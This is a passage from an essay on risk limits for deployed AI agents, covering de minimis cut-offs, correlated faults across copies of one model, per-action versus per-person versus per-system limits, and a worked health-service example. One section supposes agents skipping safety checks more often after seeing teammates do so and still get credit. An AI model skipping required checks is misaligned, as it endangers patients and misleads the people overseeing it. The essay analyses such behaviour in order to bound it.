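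The philosophers Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson go further in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), arguing that a cut-off can lead people to ignore even a certain death. Suppose somebody is sure to die in one of 200 million equally likely ways. Each way has a probability of 1 in 200 million, which is below Rid and colleagues' cut-off, so someone who ignored every risk below it would see no risk at all. People could avoid this mistake by adding up the probabilities first, but then they would need information about all the tiny risks that the cut-off was supposed to let them ignore.

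Defenders of cut-offs reply that everyone needs one. The philosopher Nicholas Smith compares decisions with engineering, where every measurement has a tolerance because nobody can make a part to an exact size. People can't list every possible outcome of an action either. Someone who took every probability seriously would also be easy to exploit. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger with no weapon persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. The man doubts the promise, but the mugger can always promise a reward large enough to outweigh the doubt.

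An agent that had to rule out every way a reminder could kill somebody would never send one, so a developer has to leave some risks out. But the objections show that the cut-off should apply to the combined risk of everything the developer leaves out.

Suppose the limit is one expected death per billion actions, and the developer reserves 1% of it for risks that nobody examines. Together, those risks must then stay below one expected death per 100 billion actions, which is 1,000 times stricter than Rid and colleagues' cut-off. Testing could not show this directly, since it would take about 300 billion actions without a death. The developer would need another reason for confidence, such as the agent having no access to medical equipment.

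### When every copy makes the same mistake

Expected deaths can be added up even if the risks are connected. But the same expected total can describe very different situations.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI agent that has a 1% chance per year of developing a fault that kills one patient. The expected number of deaths is 10 a year. If different companies built the agents independently, most years would have between 4 and 16 deaths. If every hospital uses the same model and the fault affects all copies at once, each year has a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 1,000.

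A limit on expected deaths treats these two cases as equal, but there are good reasons to consider the second worse. If ten hospitals have a problem, the others can take their patients and warn one another, but if all 1,000 have it, there is nowhere to send anyone. A shared fault can also stay hidden for decades, so a good safety record is weaker evidence of safety. However, using one model has the advantage that a single correction can repair every copy.

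In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, using a risk-aversion factor of 1.2 for early deaths. If this is an exponent, 1,000 deaths in one accident count as 1,000^1.2, or about 4,000. At a 1% chance per year, the shared fault would then score 40, while ten separate deaths would still score ten.

The exponent is a value judgement, and people could reasonably choose another. Some may think a death matters equally no matter how many others happen on the same day. They could still support a separate limit on how many people one fault can affect, because hospitals need to be able to cope.

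### When agents influence one another

Simple addition also assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a group as it did when developers tested it alone. That may be wrong if agents can see and copy one another's work.

Suppose agents working alone skip a safety check in 1% of jobs, but in 20% of jobs once they have seen a teammate skip it and still get credit. (Both figures are invented.) Over 1,000 jobs, skipped checks would rise from 10 to 200. A developer who tested agents only one at a time would expect the lower number.

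A simple formula shows how much difference copying could make. Suppose each agent that skips a check leads *r* others to do the same on average, and each of those leads *r* more. If *r* is below 1, the total is

first cases ÷ (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the total is twice the number of first cases, and if *r* is 0.9, it is ten times that number. If *r* is 1 or more, the behaviour can keep spreading until few agents are left to copy it. Separating agents into small groups that can't see one another's work would limit the spread, but it would also stop the groups from sharing useful discoveries.

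Armstrong and Levinstein warned in 2015 that many low-impact AI systems could together have a large impact. They suggested making each system indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce. They called this a patch for one problem and wanted a proof that no similar problems remained.

Indifference might stop systems from deliberately working together, but their effects can still add up by accident. Suppose a clinic's booking site crashes if it receives more than 500 requests at once, and at eight in the morning the agents of 1,000 patients each send one. Without any one of those agents, the site would still have received 999 requests and crashed, so each agent has no impact compared with a world in which only that agent is off. The damage shows up only if the baseline is a world in which all of them are off.

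No limit on a single agent would prevent this crash, since one request is harmless. Somebody responsible for the whole group would have to act, for example by making the agents wait their turn.

### Per action, per person or per system

A developer or regulator could limit the risk from each action, the yearly risk to each person, or the total yearly risk from a whole system. The table shows what each limit would do.

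| Limit | What it prevents | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | A single very risky step | Any number of slightly risky steps |
| Per affected person per year | Many small risks falling on one person | A total that grows with the number of people |
| Per deployed system per year | A large total from one system | Most of the risk falling on a few people |

A limit per action is the easiest to apply because an agent can check each action against it before acting. It also best fits the legal definition of minimal risk. But review boards apply that definition to studies that people join only occasionally, whereas an agent may affect someone every day.

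A limit per person is fairer, but it is harder to enforce across many systems. Adding up one person's risk exactly would require a record of every AI system that had affected them, which would seriously threaten privacy. The nuclear goals avoid this problem by using the average person near the plant. A regulator could similarly use averages for groups, such as patients who see a doctor every week. An average for all patients would hide the higher risk to those who use the system most.

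A limit per system gives the developer a reason to make the system safer as it grows, but also a reason to divide it into several systems and claim a separate allowance for each. Copies of the same model should therefore share one allowance, since they may have the same faults.

### Dividing an allowance among three jobs

Suppose a health service with 10 million patients wants an agent to do three jobs. It considers three limits:

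- **Per action:** a risk of death of 0.06 per million, the same as an average car trip.
- **Per patient per year:** 0.5 per million. The service treats AI as one of the rail rule's 20 technical systems, which gives it 10 per million, then assumes that each patient is exposed to 20 AI systems. The result happens to equal the nuclear limit for accidental deaths.
- **For the whole system per year:** one expected death, which the service chooses itself.

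The next table shows how much of each job the limits would allow if the agent did nothing else. The risks are invented.

| Job | Risk of death per million actions | Allowed by the limit per action? | Most actions per patient per year | Most actions by the system per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reminder | 0.0001 | Yes | 5,000 | 10 billion |
| Move a routine appointment | 0.001 | Yes | 500 | 1 billion |
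| Pass on an urgent referral | 0.1 | No | 5 | 10 million |

In a typical year, the service expects to need 500 million reminders, 100 million appointment changes and 1 million urgent referrals. The reminders would cause 0.05 expected deaths, the appointment changes 0.1 and the referrals 0.1, for a total of 0.25. The whole workload is therefore comfortably within the system's limit.

The per-action limit would forbid the urgent referrals, which are probably the agent's most valuable work, but allow 20 billion reminders, which would be expected to cause two deaths. If staff would otherwise forward the referrals at a risk of 0.3 per million, banning the agent from doing so would add 0.2 expected deaths a year. When an agent replaces people, the service should count only the risk the agent adds beyond theirs.

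The limit per patient, 0.5 per million, allows nearly everything the service does. A patient who gets 50 reminders and ten appointment changes faces a risk of only 0.015 per million, but someone with six urgent referrals in a year would exceed the limit. Very sick patients also gain the most from fast referrals, so the service could approve the extra risk as one with a direct benefit and have a doctor check each referral after the fifth.

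If the service grew to 60 million patients with the same needs, the agent would cause 1.5 expected deaths a year and exceed the system's limit, even though no patient's risk had changed. The service could raise the limit in proportion to the number of patients, much as the nuclear advisers proposed a limit per unit of electricity. That would let a useful system expand, but the number of deaths could grow indefinitely. Keeping the limit at one death would require the service to cut the agent's risk to each patient by a third before expanding.

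These sums leave out faults that affect many patients at once. Suppose the agent has 10 million patients, and an update has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would kill one patient in 10,000. If everyone received the update at once, the flaw could kill 1,000 people. The update would therefore add ten expected deaths, which is far above the limit.

The service could first give the update to 10,000 patients. If this trial caught the flaw 95% of the time, the expected number of deaths from the update would fall to about 0.5. Adding the expected deaths from ordinary work would bring the total to about 0.76, which is within the limit.

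But two-thirds of that total would come from a single flaw. The NRC's advisers supported the principle that no single issue should account for more than about 10% of a safety goal. To reduce the expected deaths from this flaw to 0.1, the trial would have to catch it about 99% of the time. The service could reach 0.1 more easily by adding a second trial or keeping a staff check that doesn't depend on the model.
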